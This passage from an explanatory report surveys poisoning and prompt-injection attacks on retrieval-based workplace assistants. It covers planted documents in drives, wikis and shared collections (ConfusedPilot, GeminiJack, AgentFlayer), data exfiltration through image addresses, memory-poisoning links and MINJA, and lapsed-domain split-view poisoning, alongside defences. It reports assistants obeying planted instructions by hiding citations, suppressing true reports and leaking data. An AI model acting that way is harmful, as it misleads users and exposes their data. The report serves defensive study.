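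The same rule does little to protect the person who receives the email. EchoLeak needed only documents that the victim was allowed to read, and the assistant used the victim's own access to get them for the attacker. An attacker might therefore gain more from one email to a finance director than from 200 to other staff.

Companies can also treat outside messages differently from internal ones. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text before it reaches the model and instructing the model not to carry out commands in the marked part. Microsoft's patches reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, though employees might lose some useful answers as a result. A help desk can't exclude outside messages, because nearly everything it handles comes from outside.

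Marking is likely to work better against instructions than against false claims. A model can ignore instructions in a customer's ticket and still repeat its claim about error 47 as fact. A similar instruction did little against SafeGEO's deceptive pages. Software also has to keep the mark when it copies the text, or the Jira version of a customer's ticket will look internal again.

For assistants that can act, Waizel and colleagues suggest rules that block or flag any attempt to create, add or edit records. Requiring a person to approve such changes would keep one ticket from spreading across a company's systems unnoticed, but the assistant could still repeat a false claim in its answer.

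Human review is practical for knowledge articles because a team publishes far fewer articles than it receives tickets. A reviewer who knows thermostats would probably notice advice to bypass a safety switch but might miss a slightly wrong returns period, especially if they check only the style. Review achieves little if the assistant also searches the raw tickets, so the thermostat company could limit the assistant to the articles when it answers customers and leave the tickets to staff.

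### Missing success rates

None of these disclosures gives a success rate over many attempts. A researcher needs only one working demonstration to show that a flaw exists, and the company needs only to reproduce that demonstration to fix the flaw. But language models can respond differently to the same text, and each demonstration may have followed any number of failures.

Even a low success rate would leave companies at risk, because sending email costs almost nothing. If one email in a hundred worked, an attacker who emailed 500 employees at different companies would expect about five successes.

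The lack of published success rates makes defences hard to judge. When a company announces a patch, outsiders learn that the reported attack no longer works, but not how often a reworded version would succeed. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce could measure this on their own systems by testing many variants of a reported message against thousands of ordinary questions, before and after the fix, and they could publish both rates.

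## Writing to shared company drives and internal wikis

Strangers can email a company, but usually only employees can save files on its drive or edit its internal wiki, and a workplace assistant searches what employees write. Suppose a trainee at the thermostat company drafts a note on returns, gets the time limit wrong and saves it in a folder that everyone can open. Months later, the sales director asks the assistant how long customers have to return a faulty unit, and the trainee's note is among the five passages the model reads. The director has never heard of the note and might not have trusted it. A dishonest employee could plant false information in the same way.

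### Who may read and who should be believed

Copilot checks what the person asking is allowed to read, so it won't show a trainee the board's salary file. But search software seldom checks whether the person who wrote a document knows the subject.

Companies usually use role-based access control, which gives each role, such as accountant or engineer, its own read and write permissions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as a way to stop unauthorized people before they can search or corrupt the collection. It keeps most outsiders out, but employees who can write to a folder can save a file on any subject there. A trainee who can write to a project folder can put a returns policy in it, and the assistant searches that folder like any other.

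Write permissions are also often loose. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, notes that many storage systems rely on people to manage access by hand, and that employees in many organisations may have unrestricted access to all stored data. The review is mostly about leaks, but where that access includes editing, any employee could also plant text.

Internal wikis tend to be even more open, because many let any employee edit any page. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists enterprise wikis and shared documentation among the private places where an attacker could plant text, and cites earlier work in which one poisoned document was enough to produce a wrong answer. Company wikis keep a history of edits, as Wikipedia does, but few companies have anyone watching the changes. Nobody seems to have measured how long a false sentence stays on a company wiki before someone corrects it.

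Computer scientists have treated secrecy and trustworthiness as separate problems since the 1970s. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model for protecting data integrity forbids people and programs from reading anything written at a lower level of trust than their own. A company that followed this rule strictly would stop its director from reading junior staff's reports. Companies instead let people read widely and judge each author. If an assistant reads the reports for them, they may not see who wrote each one.

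The score $S(Q,T)$ depends only on the question and the text, so a sentence gets the same score whether the director or a trainee wrote it. A search library such as FAISS stores vectors under ID numbers and returns the IDs of the vectors closest to the question. It doesn't track document ownership or write permissions (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *TriShieldRAG*), so the surrounding system has to enforce both.

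The assistant's search system needs a separate record linking each ID in its index to a file, the file's owner and the people who may open it. Storing the owner's name is much easier than deciding whom to trust on each subject, because somebody has to make that decision for returns, salaries, safety and everything else people ask about. The index also needs its own protection, since anyone who can write to it directly bypasses the drive's permissions.

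### ConfusedPilot

In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues tested what an employee with ordinary access could do to Copilot as it worked that year. The title refers to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into misusing those privileges. The researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public set of test questions, and explained the attacks using an invented clothing company.

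In one example, Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing that jacket sales rose. Eve, who works under her, saves a false report that they fell. Bob, the executive sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

The attacker, Eve, failed when she only planted a false report. Copilot gave the user, Bob, the results from both the true and false reports with a link to each, and the researchers reasonably assume that he would suspect one of them. Eve did better when she included instructions for Copilot in the false report, or when she took advantage of the delay before Copilot's answers reflected a deletion.

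| What the attacker does | What Copilot did |
|---|---|
| Adds a sentence claiming that the false report overrides all other documents | Used only the false report, with a link to it |
| Also asks Copilot not to cite the report, for privacy reasons | Gave the false account with no link |
| Also labels the report confidential | Declined to answer, although Alice's report was available |
| Deletes the false report after Copilot has indexed it | Kept using it briefly, with a dead link |
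| Asks about a confidential file that its owner shared by mistake and then deleted | Kept revealing its contents briefly |

In the first attack, Eve can stop Bob from hearing about Alice's report, even though she can't edit or delete it. The added sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file. It didn't have to match a particular question, whereas Zou and colleagues wrote their planted text for one question at a time.

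The attack works because the model receives the documents and its instructions as one piece of text. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't think developers can simply forbid models to follow instructions found in documents. For example, if an employee asks Copilot to summarize last season's sales using the company's guide to writing summaries, the model has to follow the instructions in the guide.

Every attack that relied on added text changed Copilot's answers within 12 minutes. The first attack took 74 seconds with one false file among 100 genuine ones on the subject, and 406 seconds with 50 false files among 500 genuine ones. An attack still worked when the attacker could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, but the delay with five false files rose from 336 to 587 seconds. The researchers don't explain why.

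Deleted documents briefly kept affecting answers. A false report disappeared from Copilot's answers about 42 seconds after Eve deleted it. If she removed only the false passage, it lasted 74 seconds. For confidential text, the corresponding times were 164 and 183 seconds. To mislead Bob with a file that no longer exists, Eve would therefore have to delete it less than a minute before he asks, which she could rarely arrange. The delays may have changed, because Microsoft now says it indexes new files on shared SharePoint sites daily. If deletions wait for the same daily run, a deleted file could affect answers for hours.

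False text lasts much longer if somebody copies it. If Bob saved Copilot's answer in a planning document, the false figures would remain in a file under his name even if Eve then deleted her report, and Copilot could use that file to answer other people. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say they successfully combined two of the attacks in this way.

The paper reports how long an answer took to change but gives no success rates. Its printed answers pair Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's claim that sales fell, although Eve's report gave much smaller amounts. The paper doesn't explain this, so the answers may be illustrations rather than exact transcripts.

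### Microsoft's response and the question of blame

Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix for ConfusedPilot, but it has patched several Copilot flaws that researchers reported later. These include EchoLeak and the flaws that Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes, some of which let an attacker extract data through Copilot or leave instructions in its memory. Blocking data extraction would not stop Bob from reading a false sales figure.

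RoyChowdhury and colleagues recommended another Microsoft tool, Prompt Shields, which scans documents and users' requests for signs of an attack. They warned that it would miss some attacks and block some honest requests. Like email filters, it can detect little in a report that is merely false.

On their *ConfusedPilot* project page, the researchers report seeing the same problem outside Microsoft, in systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. There they mainly blame organisations that set up access control badly, whereas in the paper they put more weight on how language models handle text. The paper's explanation fits their example better, because Eve did nothing that her permissions forbade. Tighter permissions would leave her fewer places to save the report, but she would presumably still have her own team's folder. The researchers also acknowledge on the project page that a perfect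 hierarchy of permissions is hard to build.

### What the assistant adds for a dishonest employee

An employee like Eve, who can save a false report on a drive, can also email it to the director or repeat it in a meeting. The assistant doesn't let her write anywhere she couldn't before. She also risks losing her job, and the drive normally records who saved each file, so an investigator can probably find her. In the plain case, Copilot helped Bob by showing him the contradiction. If he had looked through the folder himself, he might have opened only Eve's report.

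The assistant also adds little risk when an insider quietly edits a genuine document, because anyone who opened the document would read the same false information. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate project, RAGShield, that examined edits such as changing a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The vectors before and after the edit had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a filter that compares vectors could hardly detect the change.

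The assistant does add reach. Without it, Eve needs Bob to find and open her file. With it, her text can reach anyone who has permission to open the file and asks about the subject. Suppose that six people a month would open the trainee's note about returns, while 50 ask the assistant about returns. If the note reaches the model for half of those questions and affects two-fifths of the resulting answers, ten people get the wrong limit, most of whom would never have seen the note. (All these figures are invented.)

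An AI assistant that answers from a shared drive or wiki removes the clues that would make a reader cautious, such as an unfamiliar author, a folder full of drafts or amateurish formatting. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of an assistant for building rules, found that the system gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

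Finally, the assistant can omit the author's name or give the wrong one. If Eve emailed Bob a lie, her name would be on it, but in the second ConfusedPilot attack, Copilot gave him the same lie without a source. In the deletion example, Copilot named Alice as the author of the false report, although the dead link was to Eve's file.

These advantages matter more in large companies. Eve gains little in a team of eight who read one another's files, but a director in a company of 20,000 routinely asks about offices and products whose staff they have never met, and may see a junior employee's file only because the assistant retrieved it. A senior employee whom people already believe has less need of the assistant's authority.

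### Files from outside the company

Outsiders can get text into a drive too. In Google Drive, a stranger can share a document with an employee, and it appears among the files shared with that person. Companies also invite contractors and suppliers as guests. A guest with editing rights on a project site can add files there, and those files can affect the assistant's answers to everyone who uses the site. Some employees create links that let anyone who has them edit a file, and those links can be forwarded to people who were never meant to have them.

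Attackers could exploit GeminiJack, a Gemini Enterprise flaw that Noma reported, by sharing a Google document that contained hidden instructions, which was one of several possible methods, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The instructions made Gemini search the victim's mail, calendar and files. Gemini then put what it found into an image's address, and the victim's browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

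Noma Security's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explain that an organisation chooses in advance which sources the system may search, and that the system can then search them to answer any user's questions. An administrator who approves employees' Google documents as a source may therefore also be approving documents that strangers share with those employees.

Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, Google confirmed receiving the report in August, and the two companies had resolved it by November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, its tool for building search services, which the flaw also affected. (Google has since renamed the tool Agent Search, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*.) Noma wrote that the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content. But its research lead, Sasi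 Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders have little basis for judging how general the fix is. The OECD's AI incident monitor classes the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm (*Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data*, 2025).

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, another demonstration from 2025, targeted a company drive through a file uploaded to ChatGPT. The victim uploaded a file containing invisible text and asked for a summary. The text made ChatGPT search the victim's connected Google Drive for secret keys and send them out through an image address. OpenAI already checked image addresses before loading them, but Zenity got past the check by using a hosting service that ChatGPT accepted.

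The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that an attacker only had to share a document with the victim. In Zenity's own account, the victim has to upload it, which makes the attack considerably harder because the attacker must persuade someone to do so or wait until they do. Zenity suggests that a dishonest employee could make this more likely by hiding instructions in every file they can edit, but doesn't report trying it.

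### Approving documents before the assistant searches them

The study of building rules found that its most effective defence was a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash for each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing one digit changes the code. A manifest should therefore stop the $15,500 edit, which barely changes the vectors, if the software rechecks files when they change. The study advises organisations to treat the right to add documents as a privileged role.

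The software also has to apply the list before indexing. The study's system was built on LightRAG, which extracts descriptions of people, things and rules from each document and links them in a graph. When the software filtered out a document's passages after indexing, those descriptions still reached the model.

An attacker may not need to contradict an approved rule. In every case the study tested, the system repeated fabricated notices that a rule had changed. An employee at the thermostat company could leave the returns policy alone and save a memo saying that a shorter limit applies from Monday. The study recommends that answers include the edition and starting date of the rule they are based on, and that people check any announced change against the official source.

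A manifest works better for forty policy documents than for a drive where employees change hundreds of files a day. A company could keep both collections and have its assistant answer policy questions only from the approved documents. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) similarly separates the documents a user can search and read from the sources that may supply rules for interpreting them. The assistant could then use a salesperson's note as evidence that one customer returned a unit after 50 days, but not to determine how long customers have to return one.

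Such restrictions prevent the assistant from answering some legitimate questions. The building-rules study advises organisations to report how many legitimate questions the system still answers along with the attack success rate, because an assistant that refuses nearly everything would also resist planted text very well.

Approval checks can also fail when the attacker is a trusted insider. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test in which a check based only on provenance worked no better than no defence against an insider with valid signing credentials. *MemSentry* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulation of an assistant's stored memory, where the software multiplied part of the risk score by one minus the writer's trust score. A verified insider had a trust score of 1, so that part was always zero, and the software never blocked the insider's text automatically. It could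 still send text to a human reviewer. When the insider had no authorization, it did so in every case that needed review, but with full authorization it did so in between 3% and 91% of those cases, depending on which classifier it used.

### Showing the author and limiting outside files

An assistant can restore the author's name by listing the owner, team and date of each document behind an answer. Ordinary software should compile that list from the search results, because a model that writes its own citations may follow a planted request to leave one out. The list should also keep the owner's name after a file is deleted. Bob may not recognize Eve's name, so her job title would tell him more.

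The system could also rank documents by how far it trusts their source. Mohanty and colleagues combined trust-based ranking with a filter on new documents and a vote among three language models, which together cut the success rate of a standard attack from 79% to 1%. When they changed the planted documents' formatting to get past the filter, the ranking and the vote gave no protection, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. Their attacker was an outsider adding documents to an open collection, so the result may not apply to a company drive with reliable records of who wrote what.

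A company can exclude documents owned by external accounts from the assistant's search, keep guests' files within their own project and set editing links to expire. Employees could still open a supplier's specification themselves, but the assistant wouldn't find it. If an employee pastes the supplier's text into a new file, though, it will look internal, as with tickets copied into Jira.

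## Uploading files and changing what an assistant remembers

Many assistants let users upload files, and some also keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next. An attacker can use either feature to plant text without using the company drive. How much harm the text can do depends mostly on whose answers it affects.

| Where the text goes | Whose answers it can affect | How long it lasts |
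|---|---|---|
| A file attached to one conversation | The uploader's | Until the conversation ends |
| A collection that a team or all customers share | Everyone whose questions search it | Until somebody removes or replaces the file |
| The assistant's memory of one user | That user's, in later conversations too | Until the user deletes the entry or it expires |

Someone who attaches a false document to their own conversation misleads only themselves. An honest person may attach a file that an attacker wrote, but the effect usually ends with that conversation. Only shared collections and memory let an attacker add text that persists and affects other people.

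### Honest people who carry in an attacker's file

Suppose a support worker at the thermostat company downloads a battery supplier's PDF guide and adds it to the collection that the help assistant searches. The supplier has no account, yet its text can now reach every customer who asks about batteries. A permission check wouldn't stop this, because the worker is allowed to add files. The upload record names her, so a system that ranks documents by the uploader's trust level would treat the supplier's claims the same as her own.

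Reading a file before uploading it may not protect a user, because models usually receive text that a program called an extractor has pulled out of the file. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found that the output of all ten extractors tested differed in some way from what Word, Excel or PowerPoint displays. In one test spreadsheet, a cell stores 1,000,000, but an ordinary number format makes Excel show it as $1,000. A manager could approve a budget of $1,000 that the assistant would report as $1,000,000. Extractors can also drop text that people see, such as a safety limit in the footer of a manual.

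Li tested five such files ten times each on eight products in October 2026. The products adopted the false reading, without mentioning any discrepancy, in 64% of trials overall. The rate was 100% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Google's coding agent Antigravity. The files contained no instructions, so filters that look for instructions would miss them.

In all these tests, the product read the file for the person who supplied it. Li argues that the same file in a shared index could affect other users' answers, but did not test this. This is plausible because software that fills an index often uses the same extractors. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*. Their 19 ways of hiding or altering text in Word, PDF and web files succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios on five common document loaders, and also worked on complete RAG systems,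 including Google's NotebookLM. Few tests follow a file from an honest employee's upload to a colleague's wrong answer.

An operator could strip hidden text before indexing, but *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) concludes that this misses most of the mismatches. In the budget example, nothing is hidden. Rejecting files with odd formatting would also block many legitimate ones, since Li found number formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of 917 ordinary spreadsheets. Li's defence uses the file's formatting to work out what a person would see, and passes only that to the model. The support worker and the model would then read nearly the same text, but she would still have to judge whether the supplier's claims are true.

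### Weak separation inside shared collections

A dishonest user may be able to change more of a shared collection than its owner intended. Open WebUI is a free chat assistant that organisations run on their own servers, and it lets teams share document collections. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2742* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in Open WebUI that let anyone who could read a shared collection overwrite its files. The person who reported the flaw tested it on version 0.8.3, using marker text that the model would then repeat to any other user who asked about the document. The file's owner got no warning, and no log recorded the change. Version 0.8.6 fixed the flaw.

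Another flaw let read-only users add files to an Open WebUI collection before version 0.10.0, according to *CVE-2026-59217* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. It has a severity score of 4.3, compared with 7.1 for the overwriting flaw. Overwriting does more damage because it also removes the true text, but an added file can still change an answer if it ranks above the genuine file.

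Some systems store several customers' documents together. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54601* (2026) describes a flaw in FastGPT, another platform of this type, that let one customer's user read, change and delete another customer's data if they knew certain identifiers. These notices show that the flaws existed, but not how many organisations were exposed or whether anyone exploited them.

Search can also mix customers when nobody has broken the write permissions. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a shared index that ranked documents by relevance and didn't check who owned them. One customer's searches brought up another's data in 98% to 100% of attempts. They measured leaks and planted nothing, but if customer B's question can bring up customer A's document, A can also write a document for B's questions to find. Their remedy is to return only

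$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u,d) = \mathrm{permit}\},$$

the documents $d$ in the collection $D$ that are relevant enough to the question $q$ and that the policy $P$ permits the user $u$ to see. This check eliminated the leaks.

Some databases check permissions while they search, but others search first and then discard what the user may not see. In the second case, other customers' documents take up places in the results before the software removes them. Arceo and Narsing warn that searches of large collections then return fewer of the right documents. An attacker might exploit this, though Arceo and Narsing did not test it. If the search fetches ten passages and eight belong to the attacker, the assistant has two left to answer from. The planted text never reaches the model, but it may keep out the passage with the correct answer.

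### Links that write to an assistant's memory

An assistant's long-term memory is a small corpus that the assistant writes itself. It saves details such as the user's job or preferred style and uses them in later conversations. Xu and colleagues therefore classify attacks on memory as corpus poisoning.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were promoting themselves through AI assistants' memory, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, or sometimes a similar link in an email. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, and the assistant runs it. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complies, it saves this as though the user had asked for it. With the most aggressive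 requests, companies tried to store whole passages of marketing copy.

Microsoft checked AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools make it easy for website owners to add such buttons.

The numbers are counts of attempts. The post doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any later answer changed. In its demonstration, a fictional website ended up in the assistant's list of saved memories. The post's story of a finance director who commits millions to a supplier after such a click is hypothetical. Microsoft says effectiveness varies between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

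Researchers could fairly easily make the missing measurement by asking the same shopping questions from two accounts, only one of which has the planted entry, and comparing the recommendations. A page written for generative engine optimization has to compete with other pages for each question, whereas a saved entry might bias the answers to many questions.

### What outside text can get an assistant to save

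In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted text in the web pages, emails, files and other material that two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, handled during ordinary tasks. They checked whether the agent had saved the text. Then, in a new session, they asked a question on a related subject and checked whether the text affected the response.

| What the planted text contains | OpenClaw saved it | OpenClaw then used it | HERMES saved it | HERMES then used it |
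|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An order that takes effect when the user says yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated many times | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A plausible false fact, with no order | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

The "used" columns cover only cases where the agent had saved the text, so the overall chance that it saves and then uses the text is the product of the two rates. For the plausible false fact, that chance is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. Averaged over all attack types tested, including one that applies only to HERMES, it is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

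Both agents ran the same language model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, which makes retrieval almost certain. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The rates assume that the user later asks about a related subject. In the email and web tests, Dash and colleagues also gave the agent the text directly, marked as outside data, so the agent didn't have to find it.

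The study excludes memory that several people share, so the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the memory's only user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also studies text that arrives through an agent's tools. It criticises an earlier attack for working only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

### Planting memories by asking questions

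If many users share one memory, an attacker can plant text just by using the assistant. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) test one such attack, MINJA, on agents that store past questions with the reasoning behind each answer and fetch similar cases as examples. For example, an attacker using a hospital's agent asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's records are now under patient B. The agent accepts the claim and stores the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, removing more of the claim each time, until the stored question looks ordinary but the reasoning still leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent follows the stored examples and looks up the wrong patient.

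Across three agents, 98.2% of the attacker's questions planted the intended reasoning, and the agents then followed it on 76.8% of later questions about the target. The attack assumes that users share one memory. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that many agent frameworks use shared memory and that a ChatGPT setting, "Improve the model for everyone", lets users share saved memories. The ChatGPT example is weak, since that setting controls whether OpenAI may use people's conversations for training and doesn't put one person's memories into another's account. The assumption suits a hospital agent that learns from all its staff better than it suits a personal assistant.

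In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) also assumed shared memory, but questioned the assumption that it starts almost empty. Their attack on a health-records agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 7%. With a small Llama model, it fell from 53% to zero.

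This doesn't show that MINJA fails in practice, because Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and one question. Their main comparison used two attack queries, while Dong and colleagues used fifteen for each target in their hospital tests. The agent that Sunil and colleagues tested also compared questions by spelling instead of meaning, which favours honest records that contain only the right patient number. But the honest queries that Dong and colleagues mixed in with the attack were never about the target. A patient with several correct records may therefore be fairly safe, while a new patient is as exposed as an obscure subject is in web search.

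### Controls on what an assistant remembers

Asking the user before saving anything should stop many of these attacks, since someone who clicked for a summary would probably wonder why the assistant wants to remember a software company. But OpenClaw most often saved the kind of planted order that waits for the user to say yes, which Dash and colleagues designed around a reply that users are likely to give anyway. A yes typed in the conversation may therefore not be consent to saving anything. Ordinary software, not the model, should write the request and show the exact text to be saved and where it came from. None of these studies tested such a step.

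If an assistant lists its saved memories, users can later remove planted ones. Copilot users can view and delete saved memories or turn the feature off, and Microsoft recommends checking the list regularly. But a planted entry that calls a firm a trusted source may look like a preference the user once expressed, so the list would be more useful if it also showed each entry's date and source.

Making entries expire limits how long a planted one lasts, but it also removes genuine preferences. Sunil and colleagues propose lowering an entry's trust score as it ages. Dong and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that this does little against an attacker who plants the text just before the victim asks. Such timing is easier in a shared hospital system, where the attacker can act at any time, than with a marketing link, whose author can't know when the reader will next ask about suppliers.

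Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over the victim's account, but staff could no longer benefit from one another's past cases. Separate memories would not stop the "Summarize with AI" links, which write to the victim's own memory.

Dash and colleagues also recommend separating what the user says from what the assistant reads elsewhere, so that a web page can't save a memory as if the user had asked for it. They assume that an attacker cannot send messages as the user, but the links in effect let an attacker do this. An assistant could close this gap by treating any request filled in by a link as outside text, since its software can tell that the request came from a web address.

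Filters for suspicious entries help only partly. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of planted text that contained explicit signs of an attack, but only 43% of text that looked like ordinary information. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, planted memories corrupted 55% to 67% of cases with no defence, and cleaning the stored memories reduced the rate to 27%. When Dong and colleagues used a language model to screen queries to a hospital agent, a general instruction to flag anything risky also flagged 34 of 50 honest queries. An instruction written for the patient-swapping attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries to the hospital agent, but none of the 135 in an online shopping test.

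## Third-party data feeds and lapsed web addresses

When a worker uploads a document to an assistant's collection, someone can read it first. With a feed, the operator approves a source once and then indexes whatever it sends, such as news, security bulletins, software documentation, product data or the pages on a list of web addresses. Suppose the thermostat company's assistant re-reads 300 pages on manufacturers' and regulators' websites every week. An employee checked the pages when drawing up the list, but nobody has read them since. An attacker who later gains control of one of those sites, or who can contribute to it, can get text into the collection under the original approval.

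### Buying an address that is already on the list

An attacker can cheaply take control of a site by buying its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues studied this attack in large image datasets. Unlike their frontrunning attack on Wikipedia, this attack doesn't have to be timed, because the buyer controls the address for as long as they keep paying for it.

The maintainers of these datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and leave out the pictures themselves for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the pictures separately. The list is fixed, but the owner of an address can change what it returns. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who uses it later may get different pictures from the same address.

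"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also had it for sale. It left out domains held by speculators, ranked the rest by pictures per dollar, and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control on a given budget.

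By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, although a table in the same paper gives somewhat lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed. In a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in a much larger set from 2022. New datasets can also be exposed, because domains can expire during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

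An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and answered every request with "not found". Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

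"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found no evidence that anyone had bought lapsed domains to tamper with a dataset's pictures. In CC3M, a dataset whose original pictures were still available, only one domain had changed both its pictures and its owner, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million of about 408 million pictures had changed by August 2022, but nothing in a sample of a few thousand domains looked malicious. The search covered only two datasets, and so many pictures change for ordinary reasons that a small attack would be easy to miss.

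### From training sets to a corpus that re-reads its sources

Carlini and colleagues tested only training sets, so the following comparison with retrieval is inference. The biggest difference is that a team keeps the original training pictures if it downloaded them before a domain changed hands, while a corpus that re-reads its sources replaces the good page with the buyer's page at the next visit. Frequent refreshing helps against a false Wikipedia edit because the correction arrives sooner, but with a lapsed domain it brings in the false text sooner, and that text stays until the operator drops the address.

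Someone who buys a web page's address also has more control than someone who buys a picture's address, because they write the whole passage that the assistant will read. The buyer of a picture's address can't change the caption in the published list.

As with Wikipedia, the percentages matter much less for retrieval, because an attacker needs only one address on the right subject. If the thermostat company's list relies on 200 domains, and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one lapses is

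$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

Most lapsed domains would be no use to an attacker, but the useful ones may be more likely than average to lapse. When a thermostat manufacturer goes out of business, it stops paying for its website, but its thermostats stay in use and show error codes that people may look up. The old manual may have been the only page on the subject, so a version posted by the domain's buyer would have little competition in the search.

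A domain usually stops working for some weeks before anyone else can register it, which gives the crawler's operator some warning. The warning doesn't help if the crawler keeps the old copy and retries until the address works again, because it will then treat the buyer's page as the original site recovering. The operator could instead suspend an address after repeated failures until someone has reviewed it. They could also check whether the domain has a new registration date, which is how Carlini and colleagues looked for purchases.

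Live search has a similar problem, since a search engine may keep ranking an address based on links it earned under its previous owner. This is also an inference, but criminals already buy expired domains for the trust attached to them. Carlini and colleagues cite cases involving defunct banks and sites that hosted scripts for other websites.

### Why a hash check suits some pages and not others

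The defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed is to publish a hash of every picture along with its address. The downloader calculates the hash of whatever arrives and discards the picture unless

$$H(x_i') = h_i,$$

where $x_i'$ is the picture downloaded now from address $i$ and $h_i$ is the hash of the original. A buyer can't produce a different picture with the same hash, so this stops split-view poisoning completely, provided that the original was honest and the downloader actually checks. Two of the older face datasets already published hashes, but among the most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes as a result of the work.

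Harmless pictures change too. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed since 2018, perhaps often because a website had resized or re-encoded them. A strict check would therefore discard about 62% of the pictures still online. Looser hashes, which allow for small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a harmful picture that passes.

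The problem is worse for a feed, because the operator subscribes to get the changes. Every new price and revised bulletin would fail the hash check, whether or not the change was legitimate. A hash suits pages that should never change, such as the manual for a discontinued thermostat. The company could index that page once, keep the copy and have a person check any difference from the live version. This would protect the company from the manufacturer's lapsed domain, but not from a supplier whose safety notices change every month.

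### Documentation that coding assistants read

An attacker can add text to a source without owning it if the source accepts contributions. AI coding assistants often use online documentation services to look up how to use a software library (a package of reusable code), because libraries change faster than models' training data. Security researchers have found weaknesses in two such services.

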